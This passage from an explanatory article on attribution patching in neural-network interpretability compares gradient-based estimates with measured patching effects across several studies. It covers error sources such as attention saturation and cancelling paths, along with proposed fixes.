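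The direction of the patch also matters. If we start from the second input and replace $h_1 = 0$ with 2, the score rises from 0 to 3. But the estimate is 0, because the output unit is inactive on the second input, so its slope is zero.

Measuring the effects of $n$ units by patching each one takes $n + 2$ forward passes, one on each of the two inputs and one for each patch. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for any $n$. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, so patching each one is infeasible.

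The replacement is an activation that the network actually produces, which may not be true of a grey square or a vector of zeros. The resulting combination of activations can still be unnatural, because one unit has its value for Beijing while the others have theirs for Barcelona. But the estimate and the measurement use the same replacement, so researchers can compare them unit by unit.

### A weak match that still finds circuits

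Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, made this comparison for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. In a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects.

The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. This doesn't support Syed and colleagues' conclusion that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are, because scatter in the estimates flattens a fitted line even if there is no general exaggeration. In an ordinary fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation is $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$, so the estimated and actual effects have almost equal spreads. Syed and colleagues did show a real overestimate for several outlying edges. As they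 moved the activation gradually towards its replacement, the output curved away from the straight line that the gradient predicts.

Even so, keeping the edges with the largest estimates worked well for finding circuits, which are the parts of a network responsible for a task. Finding a circuit only requires ranking the right edges near the top. On two of three tasks, this method did better than ACDC, which measures the effect of each patch, at recovering circuits that researchers had identified by hand. Running ACDC on the edges kept by this method improved the result further. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-identified circuits are themselves imperfect.

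They also ran into the problem that Mozer and Smolensky had with squared errors. ACDC normally uses the KL divergence to measure how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. The divergence is zero before patching and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero, which makes every estimate zero.

### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how many forward passes it took to find and confirm the units with the largest effects. Attribution patching needed far fewer than patching units in random order, and also fewer than methods that patch random subsets or blocks of units. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. These results concern the ranking of units and don't show how close the estimated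 effects were to the true ones.

The method missed some important units for two reasons. One is that attention saturates. A word's attention weights depend on how well its query matches the keys of other words. With only two keys, the weight on one flattens near 1, as a two-class probability does. If a patch lowers that key's lead in matching score from 6 to 0, its weight falls by 0.4975, but the slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.015.

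The repair recalculates the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. On the city prompts with Pythia-12B, the repair accounted for most of the improvement in ranking the parts of attention heads.

The other cause is cancellation between a unit's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, which can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the size of the indirect effect is overestimated by 10%, its estimate is −0.99 and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

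To guard against this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They add up the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and divide by $L - 1$, because blocking a unit's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the network has ten layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Then one estimate is 1.00, one is 0 and eight are 0.01, which gives 1.08/9 = 0.12, so the unit no longer looks unimportant. But if the two effects truly cancelled, the method would still give about 0.11 instead of 0, so it finds missed units but also produces some false alarms.

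The evidence for cancellation is weaker than for saturation. Among the three neurons that the repair helped most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

### Better gradient rules

Both repairs keep ordinary gradients for most of the network. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) instead replaces them with the coefficients of layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs no additional passes. On a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, this raised the correlation between the estimated and measured effects of patching from 0.006 to 0.956 for the outputs of the fully connected blocks in GPT-2 Large.

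With a correlation of 0.006, the ordinary estimates were useless for these components. Kramár and colleagues had warned that attribution patching might work less well for large components than for single neurons or heads, because replacing a whole block's output is a bigger change. The improvement is impressive, but as with pixels, a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size.

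*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) deals with a different problem in attention. Suppose two words have the same value and share nearly all the attention. Lowering the matching score of one shifts its weight to the other, so the weighted average of the values hardly changes and the gradient is close to zero. The paper's method, GIM, softens the softmax in the backward pass, holds the divisors of normalization layers constant and rescales the gradients. In the paper's tests, GIM finds circuits better than other gradient methods.

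In this example, though, the small gradient correctly predicts the effect of changing one matching score. You have to change both scores to see that the two words matter, so GIM corrects for redundancy more than for an error in the approximation. This may be why *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found GIM significantly worse than plain attribution patching at predicting the effects of single components in 12 of 13 comparisons.

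### Errors in fourteen comparisons

Zhang and Wang give the most direct measurements of the error. They compared estimates with the measured effects of patching for 14 model-task combinations, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest measured effects, they reported the mean absolute error as a percentage of the range of the measured effects. They also added the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, either in one step or in five smaller steps along the path from $a$ to $a'$.

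| Task | Models | Attribution patching | Second order, one step | Second order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5 | 15–22% | 6–47% | 3–18% |
| Choosing a larger number | 4 | 7–44% | 1–34% | 7–23% (3 models) |
| Recalling a fact | 5 | 42–69% | 36–66% | 32–64% |

The error depended more on the task than on model size, and the largest models did not have the largest errors. One step increased the error only for Pythia-410M on the name task, where the patch was too large for a second-order formula.

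Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from curvature in the network after the patched component. Curvature at the component itself had a correlation of only 0.04 with the total. This doesn't contradict the attention repair of Kramár and colleagues, which applies to queries and keys, because those feed straight into a softmax and a head's output does not.

For the factual tasks, however, their explanation is incomplete. As with inputs, averaging the slope along the whole path from $a$ to $a'$ should leave no error. But averaging it over ten points left errors of 32% to 64% on the three smaller models they tried it on. On the name task with Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.8% with about four times the computation. Either the output changes too abruptly for that many points to give an accurate average, or the gradients and the patches do not correspond to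 quite the same intervention.

### Measuring the units that matter

The second-order correction also takes more computation than the patching it is meant to replace. It needs two backward passes for each head and prompt, or ten with five steps, while patching the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect.

Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the heads with a poor reliability score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. In GPT-2, this score correctly flagged a head that ranks 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction raised the head to 12th. But computing the score requires the second-order term, which is the computationally demanding part of the correction, so the score could save work only if scores from a few prompts carried over to others.

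Kramár and colleagues instead use the estimates as a filter. They rank all units by attribution patching and then patch the highest-ranked ones. This exposes every unit whose estimate was too high and replaces the estimates with measured effects. The filter misses important units whose estimates are near zero. To check for these, they patch random subsets of the remaining units and compare the results with and without each unit, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they have missed. This limit relies on the assumption that the effects of units patched together roughly add up.
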